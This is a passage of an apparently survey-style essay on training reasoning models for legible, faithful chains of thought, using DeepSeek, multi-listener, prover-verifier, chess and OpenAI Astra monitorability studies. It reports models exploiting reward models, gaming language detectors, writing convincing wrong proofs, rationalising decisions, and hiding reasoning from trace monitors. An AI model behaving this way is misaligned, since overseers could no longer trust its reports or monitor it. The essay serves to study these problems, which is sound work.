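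The effect is stronger on an easy question. If all four attempts are correct, and two are entirely in English and two are 80% in English, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the attempts differ only in language, even a small difference produces advantages of this size.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7B model distilled from R1. The model's traces increasingly mixed languages without the reward. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

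The readable examples may have cost more, at least at first:

| Stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| RLVR with language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
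| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

(CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.)

The model trained only on readable examples, before any reinforcement learning, scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples. It's fairer to compare R1-Zero with R1, in the first and last rows. R1 scored slightly higher on AIME and much higher in programming, but lower on CNMO and GPQA. Those lower scores could be a legibility tax, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

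DeepSeek also selected for clarity in the 800,000 samples by removing reasoning traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that with more steps of preference rewards, the model could learn to exploit the helpfulness reward model, so that its reward rose while its performance in programming contests fell.

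Those preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, rather than directly from people. It compared pairs of responses, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced their lengths. The two chat scores rose by about 26 and 17 points during the final stage. But the judge in those tests saw only R1's closing summary, so the improvement doesn't show that R1's reasoning traces became clearer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found plenty of gibberish in them, though the later rerun found less.

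For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with reinforcement learning and replaced its earlier mixed final stage with distillation, in which one model learns from the specialists' feedback on its own outputs. It also dropped reward models that return a single number. On tasks that are hard to check, the network that writes the responses now also grades them using rubrics. A rubric can include clarity as a criterion, but the judge is then exactly as capable as the writer, a pairing that failed in the prover-verifier game. The same failure may not occur here, since DeepSeek describes the new scoring as highly robust and its tasks are very different from grade-school mathematics.

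### Rewards for staying in one language

Language is an easy aspect of clarity to reward because a program can detect it. In early experiments at the French company Mistral, models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian, and the results were coherent but unwelcome to users. *Magistral* (2025) reports that Mistral then translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. It also added 0.1 to the reward, a smaller bonus than DeepSeek's, when the problem, the trace and the answer were all in the same language. The model mostly stopped switching languages, and its reasoning performance held up.

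Language mixing can be useful, though. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies RLVR as its main trigger and reports that forcing a model to write in one language lowered its accuracy on MATH500. In *x1* (2026), responses that mixed languages more than the starting model's had a larger net gain on a multilingual version of AIME than responses that mixed them less (0.85% versus 0.11%), but this is only a correlation.

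These findings may be compatible with Mistral's. Banning a second language after training removes something the model has learned to use, whereas a model given a bonus during training can learn to do the same work in one language.

Models can learn to pass a crude language detector without reasoning properly in the user's language. *Think Natively* (2025) applies a penalty of −1 unless a detector finds only the user's language in both the trace and the answer. A second reward encourages the reasoning to agree with an English trace. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that a model trained this way often wrote poor reasoning full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. One sample repeats a few Thai words between fragments of English and algebra.

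DeepSeek's reward would have penalised the foreign words, but a trace written entirely in Thai can still be nonsense. Rewarding any feature of a trace may improve how it looks without making it more informative.

*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that language consistency also falls in reasoning models as tasks get harder, while it stays fairly stable in ordinary models. Letting the models reason in any language, as long as they answered in the user's, didn't solve the problem. On the hardest questions, a 7B model distilled from R1 answered in the right language less than 90% of the time in six of the eight languages tested.

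### Rewards for reasoning that others can follow

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that prominent published recipes still mainly reward the outcome. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Nithin Sivakumaran, Shoubin Yu and colleagues try a reward that depends on the content of the trace.

The method uses a speaker and three listeners, all reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters. The speaker answers a question, and the researchers cut its reasoning trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Each listener gets the question with each partial trace and continues the reasoning to an answer. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, up to 9. The reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so a speaker that leads every listener to its own wrong answer still earns 9 points.

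The researchers therefore tried two ways of adding correctness. In the first, they added 3 points to the same reward when the answer was right. In the second, they trained with the listeners first and then used SFT on only the final answers, without the trace. They used 1,250 questions from five reasoning tasks and tested the models on four other benchmarks. The table gives averages across those benchmarks for Qwen3-14B.

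| Training | Accuracy | Hint credited | Early-answer score | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Listeners, then answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |
| Crediting hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | Not reported |

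"Hint credited" is how often the model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. The early-answer score is higher when the model needs more of its trace to get the answer right. A language model rated legibility using the method of Emmons and colleagues.

Correctness-only training made the traces slightly less legible and less faithful, as expected from the drift argument. Listener training improved legibility and faithfulness but lowered accuracy. When the two were combined in one reward, the model ended up less accurate than before training, and the correctness part of its reward hardly rose. This counts against the simplest form of the fourth view, in which developers add the two goals together.

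The weighting may partly explain the conflict, since the listeners could contribute three times as many points as a correct answer. Yu and colleagues also added rewards for the reasoning itself without losing accuracy, so the conflict doesn't always arise.

Training for the two goals separately worked much better. The resulting model was only 1 point less accurate than the correctness-only model and scored 3 points higher on legibility. This loss in accuracy is far smaller than the 20 points lost in the prover-verifier game, but so is the gain in clarity. The correctness-only model's traces already scored 91.1 on legibility, whereas the baseline in the game had become largely unintelligible. Nobody tested these traces on people either.

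The choice of listeners mattered, just as the size of the verifier model did in the game. On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the listeners, using three copies of the speaker preserved the accuracy gains but lost most of the improvement in crediting hints. With a single listener chosen at random, the gains largely disappeared. Different models probably fail to follow a trace for different reasons, so a speaker trained with several of them can't rely on habits that suit only one.

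The last row of the table shows that traces can look better without being more informative. Rewarding the model for crediting hints raised its score for doing so by more than 12 points, but accuracy fell by about 5 points, and the answers depended less on the reasoning than before. An evaluator who checked only whether the traces mentioned hints would have judged this model the most faithful.

*VeriLogic* (2026) replaces the listeners with a formal verifier. It splits the reasoning on logic problems into intermediate judgements, proofs and a final decision, and rewards individual parts as well as the overall result. When a proof fails, the model can use the verifier's error message to repair it. A persuasive but invalid proof earns no credit, so this reward is much harder to exploit than a language detector. However, the method works only on problems whose steps a program can check, and a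 valid step can still be hard for a person to follow.

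## The view that a model should solve first and explain afterwards

The fifth view is that a solver should work in whatever way produces the most right answers, and a second model, or a later stage of the same one, should write for the reader. On this view, joint training doesn't need to put pressure on the text in which the model thinks, though most attempts do. Mathematicians work similarly when they fill a notepad with guesses and dead ends, then write a proof that leaves most of them out.

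Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested separating the thinking from the proof. The multi-listener experiment gives the idea some support, since training for readable traces and correct answers in separate stages preserved accuracy better than combining them in one reward.

Another argument is that a trace was never meant for readers. Du and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues, who describe a trace as an "externalized computational state", which is closer to working memory than to a message. If that's right, a trace doesn't need good prose.

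In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki adds a safety reason for leaving the trace alone. He argues that if training scores only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its trace. Rewarding a presentable trace could create that incentive, whereas developers can freely polish a separate explanation. Yan and Hewitt's models wrote misleading traces after training with faulty rewards, so this protection is only partial.

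### A solver and a translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee turn the idea into a game. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution step by step. As in the original game, a small verifier model scores the rewritten solution, and the prompt gives the translator one of two roles.

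The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and make it convincing, while the sneaky translator has to make a wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the right answer, so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

They also change what completeness means. In the original game, it required the model's solutions to be correct, which Kim and Lee consider a separate matter. Write $s(x)$ for the solver's solution to problem $x$, $\tau(s(x))$ for the translation and $v$ for the verifier model's score. Completeness now requires only that

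$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\tau(s(x)))=1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\tau(s(x)))=1$$

Soundness still requires a score of 0 for every text with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. A solver that solves 57 out of 100 problems correctly can therefore be part of a perfectly checkable system, as long as the verifier model accepts the translations of its 57 correct solutions and rejects the other 43.

Kim and Lee prove that the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier model moving first, if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier model is complete and sound. The proof mostly follows the original one, but it also has to cover the case where the solver is wrong. The faithful translator then has to argue for a wrong answer, as the sneaky one does, and a sound verifier model rejects whatever it writes. The faithful translator could win approval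 by switching to the right answer, but under the theoretical reward, keeping to the role always counts for more than being convincing. It therefore keeps the wrong answer, and the verifier model's rejection warns the reader.

As with the original theorem, training may not reach this equilibrium.

### How training treats a convincing wrong answer

During training, the translator writes four versions of each solution. Kim and Lee convert the verifier model's scores to an unlimited scale and then adjust them so that the four have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $v'$ for the adjusted score, the faithful translator's reward is

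$$R=\begin{cases}-2 & \text{if the answer differs from the solver's, or } v'\le 0\\ v' & \text{if the answer matches, } v'>0 \text{ and the solver is right}\\ -v' & \text{if the answer matches, } v'>0 \text{ and the solver is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The sneaky translator gets $v'$ for a wrong solution that scores above average, and −2 for anything else.

Suppose four faithful translations have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 before the adjustment. Their standard deviation is about 2.24, which gives the values of $v'$ below. The training method, which is related to GRPO, then calculates each translation's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other three from its own.

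| $v'$ | Reward, solver right | Advantage | Reward, solver wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | +2.53 | −1.34 | +0.14 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.33 | −0.45 | +1.33 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.74 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.74 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing translation loses 1.34 points instead of gaining them, and its advantage falls almost to zero. But the penalty is weaker than it looks, because $v'$ can't exceed about 1.73 with four translations. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore always gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one, which gets −2. In this example, training favours the moderately convincing translation but still makes the most convincing one slightly more likely.

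The faithful translator also isn't told whether the solver is right, so it can learn to be less persuasive about wrong answers only if it can recognise them from the solver's working. Most of the protection against persuasive mistakes therefore has to come from the verifier model, which Kim and Lee retrain each round on translations from the current and earlier rounds.

### What the accuracy figures can show

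The solver and translator started as Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, and the verifier model as the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school word problems, and gave half to the verifier model. They ran eight rounds and tested accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
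| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Original game, reproduced | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so translation lowered accuracy only from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of about one problem.

The set-up nearly guarantees that the translator will match the solver's accuracy, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that wrote irrelevant text and then copied the answer would have been just as accurate. "Faithful" here means only that the two answers match. The prompt also included an instruction to use the same reasoning, but the reward did not depend on whether the translator did so.

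Kim and Lee didn't test whether people can check the translations, which is the important question. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but their own example shows how this can leave out a needed step. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states the first day's 42 and works out the second day's 126, but gives the answer 168 without showing the addition.

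The sneaky translator from the same round writes almost the same two steps and answers 126. A reader who looked only at the working might well prefer the sneaky version, since 126 at least appears in it. To choose correctly, the reader has to go back to the question and do the missing step. A shorter explanation therefore isn't necessarily easier to check, though one example can't show how often this happens.

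The comparison with the original game is also weak. Kim and Lee's version fell about 35 points short of the solver, compared with about 20 in OpenAI's experiment. But Kim and Lee used different models, a different reinforcement learning method and a different loss for the verifier model, and they stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Some of the 35-point gap may come from these choices.

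Kim and Lee accept that the legibility tax may have come mainly from the original prover's lack of private reasoning. If so, a single model with a private trace might do as well as a solver and a translator. Current reasoning models already have such a trace, so we don't know whether adding a separate translator would help in practice.

The tax could also reappear in a form that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right, but readers can confirm only 60 of those answers from the explanations. Joint training might produce a model that solves just those 60. The separated system provides 20 more right answers, but readers can't tell them from the 20 wrong ones. Whether the separated system is better depends on what people do with answers they can't confirm.

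### Justifying an answer and reporting how the model found it

Even a perfect translation might not describe what the solver did. A model asked for the positive number whose square is 7,396 might try 80, 90 and 85 before reaching 86. The explanation "86 × 86 = 7,396" lets anyone check the answer but leaves out the search. Leaving it out is fine here because the search doesn't affect whether 86 is right.

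An explanation written after a decision may not give the real reason for it, which matters in a case like a loan application. Suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant because of their postcode, then explains that their income is below the bank's threshold. If the income figure and the threshold are both real, the explanation justifies the decision under the bank's rules. But nobody could learn from it that an applicant with the same income and a different postcode might have got the loan.

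*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which the question influences the answer through the trace, from unfaithful reasoning, in which the model can also go straight from the question to the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't influence the answer, because the answer already exists. Changing every line of Kim and Lee's translation would not change the solver's answer. Such an explanation can at best accurately report a trace that did influence the answer.

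The kind of explanation a reader needs depends on how they will use it. A justification is enough for someone checking a proof or deciding whether to use a piece of code, as long as they are able to check it. An auditor looking for bias, or a developer checking whether a model exploited a gap in its reward, needs a report of what drove the answer. So does anyone who uses past answers to decide whether to trust the model on questions that nobody can check, because a model can reach a right answer by a method that fails on other questions.

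Students are a less obvious case. They need a method they can apply to the next problem, which may differ from both the shortest justification and the route the model took.

### Summaries of hidden traces

Commercial products already put a second stage between the trace and the reader. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed users a summary written by a model. In 2025, Anthropic said that a smaller model condensed Claude's longest traces, while users could read the shorter ones in full. Both companies presented these as summaries of the model's thinking, so a user is likely to think they report how the model found its answer.

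According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid o1's trace mainly to protect it from supervision in the long term. Users and customers who could read the raw trace would presumably want it polite and tidy, and training it to meet those preferences could make it less informative. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the trace.

Outsiders can't easily measure how well such summaries match the traces, because the traces are hidden. Even a summary that closely matches its trace can leave out a hint the model used, because the trace itself may not mention it. In Anthropic's test, when R1 used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its trace 39% of the time. If summaries kept 90% of those mentions, readers would learn about the hint about 35% of the time.

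Comparing traces with final outputs gives a rough idea of what readers miss when they see only the outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which another model, acting as a monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. The monitor did substantially better when it could see the trace than when it saw only Astra's actions and final outputs.

The trace wasn't always the better report, though. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the traces often contained what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lie to Me* (2026), however, cites an earlier study in which traces seemed more faithful than visible outputs. The relationship probably varies with the model and the task, so the summaries need to be tested separately.

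### Reasoning that never becomes text

A summary or translation needs something to work from. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, Kahn (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

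An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once before writing the next token. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before writing each token. These results are lists of numbers that people can't read. Kahn reports that looped models have matched standard ones in some studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong reason to use them.

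A looped model can still write a reasoning trace, because the loops run before each token. Astra sometimes writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who thinks much of the reaction to Astra is hype, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights, so a model with two passes isn't very different from existing models. Fifty passes would put 1,100 layers between one written token and the next, which would leave much more room for reasoning that nobody can read.

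OpenAI's researchers responded that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputes The Information's report and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design. Several of the safety experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

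In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's traces were shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap in monitorability was much smaller, although Astra remained harder to monitor on a few tests. Astra could also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing a trace. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

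It isn't clear how much of this comes from looping. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its trace, but that doesn't rule out an effect on how much the model can do without a trace. Two months later, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace. So does better pretraining, which could explain Astra's improvement even if looping contributed nothing.

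In one of OpenAI's examples, researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to think about the question in its trace. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. A translator asked to explain the answer afterwards would find no reasoning about the question in that trace, so it could only guess at how Astra had reached the name. It could still justify the answer by citing a historical source that a reader could check.

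A real report of how the model reached its answer would need evidence from inside the network. Pachocki proposes training monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity and combining them with monitors that read the trace. Such tools are still needed when the solver and explainer are separate, because developers can then give users a clear justification while the solver's reasoning becomes harder to read, and users may not notice the difference.

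## Chess: whether explanations get worse as the moves get better

A chess engine can grade both a move and much of what a model writes about it, including whether the move captures a piece, who is ahead and by how much, and how the opponent should reply. Researchers can therefore track a model's moves and its stated reasons separately during training, without relying on people's preferences about writing style.

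Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The chess site Lichess converts an advantage of $c$ centipawns into a win rate, in percent:

$$W=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A level position gives 50%, an advantage of one pawn gives 59%, and three pawns give 75%.

### A right move with wrong reasons

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king, on e7, and it is Black's turn. Black has four legal moves, but only moving to e8 draws; the others lose. If White's king then moves to d6, Black's moves to d8, and when the pawn advances to e7 with check, Black's king returns to e8. White must then either give up the pawn or leave Black with no legal move, which is a draw by stalemate.

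Suppose a model writes: "Moving to e8 is strong. White's king comes to d6, and Black replies with f8. Black's win rate is 85%. Moving to d8 gives 90%. The best move is e8."

The model chooses the right move, but almost everything else in its answer is wrong. A lone king can't win, so the win rate for e8 should be 50%, not 85%. The follow-up it suggests, f8, loses after White's king goes to d7. It also gives d8, a losing move, a higher win rate than the move it chooses. A checker that scores only the move would give this answer full marks. The explanation is easy to follow, but a player who trusted it would make a losing move next.

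### Rewarding the claims as well as the move

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* whether outcome-only training produces explanations like this one, and whether rewarding the individual claims prevents this. They call their method verifiable process supervision (VPS).

Training began with SFT on 10,000 positions analysed by the engine Stockfish. A program turned each analysis into a trace with a fixed layout. For each of the engine's top three moves, the trace lists any capture, check or forced checkmate, the advantage in pawns, the win rate and the likely continuation. It then gives the move with the highest win rate as the answer. Because the layout is fixed, a simple program can find each claim without interpreting free-form text.

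The models then trained with GRPO on chess puzzles. The reward for the move came from a small chess network that estimates the chance of winning after it. In the example above, e8 should get about 0.5 and the losing moves almost nothing. Outcome-only training used this reward plus one for the format. VPS added a third part:

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k$$

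Each $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ was 1. Six of the scores compare the trace with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis. A stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's and no credit if it is more than 10 points off, so an error of 5 points gets about half. The seventh score measures consistency: whether the model chooses the move with the highest stated win rate. A missing claim scores 0.

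The weights change during training so that the model keeps working on what it does badly. If $\mu_k$ is the running average score for claim $k$, then before any adjustment

$$w_k \propto e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$$

With $T=1$, a claim averaging 0.05 gets about 2.5 times the weight of one averaging 0.95. A minimum weight keeps the easy claims from disappearing. Qwen3-8B soon learned to recognise checks, and their weight fell from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. The weight on continuations, the hardest claim, rose to 0.24. (That gap is wider than $T=1$ allows, so the run probably used a lower value.)

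| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Continuation match | Captures right | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.399 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.183 | 0.215 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.376 | 0.615 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.463 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.330 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
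| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.362 | 0.523 | 0.985 |

Outcome-only training made both models much better at finding the best move in positions that averaged 27 legal moves, but it made their reasoning worse on nearly every measure. VPS produced the same accuracy with better reasoning than either alternative, so better reasoning did not reduce accuracy here.

The explanations were still unreliable after VPS. Qwen3-8B's win-rate claims were off by about 22 percentage points on average (an error of 0.218), more than twice the error at which a claim gets no reward. The model also misdescribed 38% of captures, mistakes a beginner could correct by looking at the board.

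### Wrong claims and missing claims

The win-rate error could have increased even if the models' stated win rates were as accurate as before, because Kim and colleagues counted a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. They report that the outcome-only models often left win rates out or gave nearly the same figure for every move. If the accuracy of the stated win rates hadn't changed, omitting an extra 21% of win rates would account for the whole increase for Qwen3-8B, and omitting an extra 59% would account for it for the Llama model.

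The smaller models' results make this explanation more likely. After outcome-only training, Qwen3-4B had a win-rate error of 1.0, the maximum possible, and a consistency of 0. It had almost certainly stopped stating win rates. Yet its continuations matched the engine's slightly better than before (0.321 against 0.297), and it found the best move 55% of the time. The model apparently kept looking ahead but dropped the win rates because they earned no reward.

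Omissions probably affect the consistency scores too. The paper concludes from the Llama model's score of 0.312 that nearly 70% of its moves contradicted its own analysis, but some of those traces may have had no win rates to compare.

The researchers tested whether the models used what they wrote by editing finished traces and checking whether the final move changed. Changing the order of the win rates changed the move in 94% of positions for VPS and 42% for outcome-only training. Replacing the move named in the conclusion changed it in 84% and 58%, respectively. The VPS traces were therefore more faithful in at least one sense, since the final move depended on them more. But VPS rewards a model for choosing the move with the highest win rate in its trace, so the training itself encourages some of this dependence. The model could also choose a move early, write the highest win rate next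 to it, and still follow the win rates when the researchers change them.

### Shortcuts

When the researchers skipped SFT and trained only on outcomes, the models didn't learn to compare moves carefully. In one trace, the model narrowed the choice to two sensible moves, then repeated the same paragraph until the trace ended without an answer. In others, the model relied on chess notation, in which "+" marks a check and "#" marks checkmate. SFT before outcome-only training made the traces tidier but didn't remove these habits. In one example, the model chose a checking move and described a forced mate in 10 with a win rate of over 99.99%, but no such mate existed.

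The form of the shortcut depended on how many tokens the model could write. With a limit of 2,048, Qwen3-4B often went through the legal moves one by one with little analysis. With a limit of 1,024, it settled on traces of about 200 tokens and was about as accurate as with 2,048. With a limit of 512, training failed. Under the 2,048-token limit, traces of 256–512 tokens led to the right move 86% of the time, compared with 27% for traces over 1,024 tokens. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that long traces reflect confusion. But harder positions would produce the same pattern, because they probably lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

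Traces without the fixed layout are hard to check automatically, so three language models graded the traces from 1 to 5. At the same accuracy, VPS traces from Qwen3-8B averaged 3.4 overall and outcome-only ones 2.6, with the largest gaps in clarity and completeness. The instructions for grading clarity favoured named moves, evaluations and win rates, which the VPS layout supplies, and didn't require the numbers to be right. For fluency, which is closer to ordinary readability, GPT-4o scored the two kinds almost equally when they came from the same training step (3.90 for VPS and 3.91 for outcome-only). One person also graded 50 traces and mostly agreed with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three judges.

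Using a language model's ratings as the reward worked badly. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini grading its reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other judges gave its traces overall scores of 2.2 and 2.6, no better than the 2.7 they each gave the model trained on outcomes alone. Many of its traces rambled like someone thinking aloud, and GPT-4o-mini may have scored this style highly because it resembles careful reasoning.

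### The same method in arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Here they could check the individual calculations and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Training | Right answer | Calculations right | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Outcome-only, no SFT | 0.760 | 0.681 | 0.647 |
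| SFT, then outcome-only | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| VPS, calculations only | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| VPS, matching only | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| VPS, both | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Outcome-only training slightly improved this model's arithmetic, although the paper's abstract says it made the arithmetic worse. The arithmetic did get worse in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a version that had not learned to reason (from 0.669 to 0.618). In both models, the final answer matched the reasoning less often.

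The partial versions of VPS are the most informative because they show that rewarding one kind of claim can improve another that isn't rewarded, at least when the two are as closely related as they are here. Rewarding only the calculations also kept the answers in line with the reasoning, at 0.817 instead of 0.621. Rewarding only the match between answers and reasoning raised the share of correct calculations from 0.658 to 0.863.

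### Learning single moves or whole lines

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) rewarded only answers and changed what the model learned before that training, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the reward. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which at first played a legal move only 8% of the time.

One copy learned mainly to reply to a board position immediately with the engine's best move. The other learned mainly from lines of play, each with four to six moves counting both sides, followed by the change in the evaluation. Both copies had 60 million tokens of training data, which included smaller amounts of other material such as written reasoning. They then went through the same reinforcement learning on four tasks: playing a good move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves.

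| Measure, before and after reinforcement learning | Single moves | Whole lines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves played | 55%, 98% | 52%, 93% |
| Average rank of those moves (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.60, 0.75 |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 48%, 83% | 48%, 88% |
| Judged quality of reasoning, out of 10 | 5.0, 2.2 | 4.9, 5.1 |

The two models ended up at similar strength. The single-move model was better at choosing its own moves, but both were right about 59% of the time when picking the best or worst of five moves. However, the single-move model's reasoning often no longer led to the move it played. In one trace, it discussed moving the king to f2 and the need to activate the rooks, then played a pawn move, b2 to b3, that it had never mentioned. The whole-line model's reasoning mostly still matched its moves.

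Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the single-move model had learned to choose good moves without being able to explain them, so it may have been rationalising a move it had already selected. That seems plausible, since it was trained mostly to give a move without any reasoning. Training on whole lines requires the model to write out how a position develops, which is closer to the reasoning it has to produce later.

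A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the quality of the reasoning. The score in the table averages its ratings of how effective the reasoning was, how efficient it was, and how well it matched the answer. The judge's ratings of how well the reasoning matched the answer correlated at 0.68 with one author's blind ratings and 0.43 with another's. This agreement is good enough to detect a large change but not to measure it precisely.

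Training on whole lines also didn't preserve reasoning quality in every run. In smaller experiments with 15 million tokens, the quality score fell from 4.2 to 2.4 after training on whole lines alone, and from 4.7 to 3.1 when whole lines were mixed with other material. With the equivalent single-move mixture, it fell from 4.7 to 2.4. The large contrast therefore comes from one pair of bigger runs on one starting model. A third large run, which used the single-move data and then the whole-line data, offers some support. It produced the strongest player of all, and the quality score fell only from 5.1 to 4.8.

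### Accuracy, legibility or faithfulness

The two studies seem to give conflicting results on accuracy. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found fewer hallucinations after outcome-only training, whichever data the model had learned from, while Kim and colleagues found more errors about captures and win rates. The difference may come largely from what they counted. Dionisopoulos and colleagues checked only the moves and pieces that a model chose to mention against the board, so they did not penalise omissions. Kim and colleagues expected a fixed set of claims and penalised every missing claim. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also rewarded models for listing legal moves, among other tasks, which would help them avoid mentioning illegal ones.

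Outcome-only training plausibly improves the claims that help a model find the move, but not the others. This fits the results of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained tiny models from scratch on chess and had them reason entirely in moves, with no English. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, yet the moves in the traces improved for both sides, and the models became more likely to play the best move they had considered. The traces contained no win rates or commentary, so the study could not show whether training neglects those claims.

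There is much less evidence of a loss of legibility. Neither study tested whether people found the traces harder to follow as training went on. The judges' overall score for the Llama model trained without SFT fell only slightly, from 2.41 at an earlier step to 2.27 at its most accurate step, and the score for Qwen3-8B barely changed. Repeated paragraphs are tedious to read, but the trace that ended in b2 to b3 was perfectly readable, and neither paper shows anything as garbled as the worst traces from OpenAI's models.

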